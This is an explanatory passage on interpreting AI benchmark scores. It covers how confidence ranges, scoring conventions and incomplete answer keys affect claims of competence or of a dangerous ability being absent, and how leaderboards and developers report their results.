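Some decisions don't require a ranking. A hospital may want to know whether a system is accurate enough to use, or a regulator may want to know whether it lacks a dangerous ability. Koyejo compares a benchmark that justifies such a decision to a certificate, and one that guides development to a compass, which only needs to point in the right direction. A certificate depends on the level of the score, and that level did not carry over when ImageNet got new photographs.

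The two kinds of claim depend on opposite ends of the range. Let T be the threshold:

- To claim that a system is competent, the lower end must be above T.
- To claim that a dangerous ability is absent, the upper end must be below T.

The ends of a range should reflect sampling error as well as the choice of convention. In the benchmark entry at the end of the previous section, the lowest of the three convention scores was 78.1%, and its sampling interval goes down to 75.5%. A buyer who requires 75% can accept the system, but one who requires 78% can't be sure it qualifies, even though all three convention scores are above 78%.

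A low score is not enough to rule out a dangerous ability. If a model completes none of 20 hazardous tasks, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 16% by the Wilson formula. To get the upper end of the range below 5%, an evaluator would need 73 tasks with no successes.

The score also depends on the scoring rule. If the grader counts only complete successes, the model might score 0 out of 73. If the grader also counts attempts that fail at a last step any user could finish, the same outputs might score 4 out of 73, or 5.5%, which is above the threshold. An incomplete answer key is especially risky here because a model that reaches the hazardous result by a method missing from the key gets no credit and looks safer than it is. When the claim is about competence, the same gap only makes the system look less capable than it is.

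If the range includes the threshold, the evidence doesn't show which side of it the system is on. Failing to show that a system is safe doesn't prove that it is dangerous. The evaluator can test more items if the problem is sampling error, or check disputed answers if the problem is the answer key. If the result depends on the scoring convention, whoever makes the decision should choose the convention that matches the harm or use in question, ideally before anyone sees the scores.

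Some thresholds depend on human performance, for example "at least as good as a typical radiologist". The human score then has to be measured on the same items and under the same convention as the system's. A fixed human score would be misleading, since the radiologists in the earlier X-ray study did much worse on cases where the reference panel had disagreed.

Requiring the worst end of the range to pass will sometimes keep a good system out of use. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that developers may hold back models because of untrustworthy scores. How much caution is reasonable depends on whom a mistake would harm. Koyejo points out that a development team that misreads a score usually wastes its own time, while a system approved too early harms people who had no say in the test. A company can also run a small trial before committing, which regulators often can't do.

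### What leaderboards and developers publish

Some leaderboards report sampling error. Mercor's shows a ± figure next to each score, and Chatbot Arena's votes can be used to calculate confidence intervals for each model's skill. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, the rules for extracting answers from a model's output, and the instructions for the language model that checks whether an answer matches the key. Readers can therefore see which scoring convention it uses, but not how the scores would change under a different one.

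In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) argues that the scores developers announce may not be comparable, because developers often publish them with very little information about the prompts, tools and evaluation method. Taken at face value, the scores Marie examined from several releases in early September made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for coding with agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

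None of these leaderboards or announcements gives a convention range. The closest examples are in research papers and include the MT-Bench scores under six rules for ties, Jha's table of tie-breaking rules, and the band that Kulshreshtha and colleagues proposed for benchmarks of personal data. A leaderboard that stores its models' outputs could produce a similar table for its scoring program's conventions without rerunning any model.
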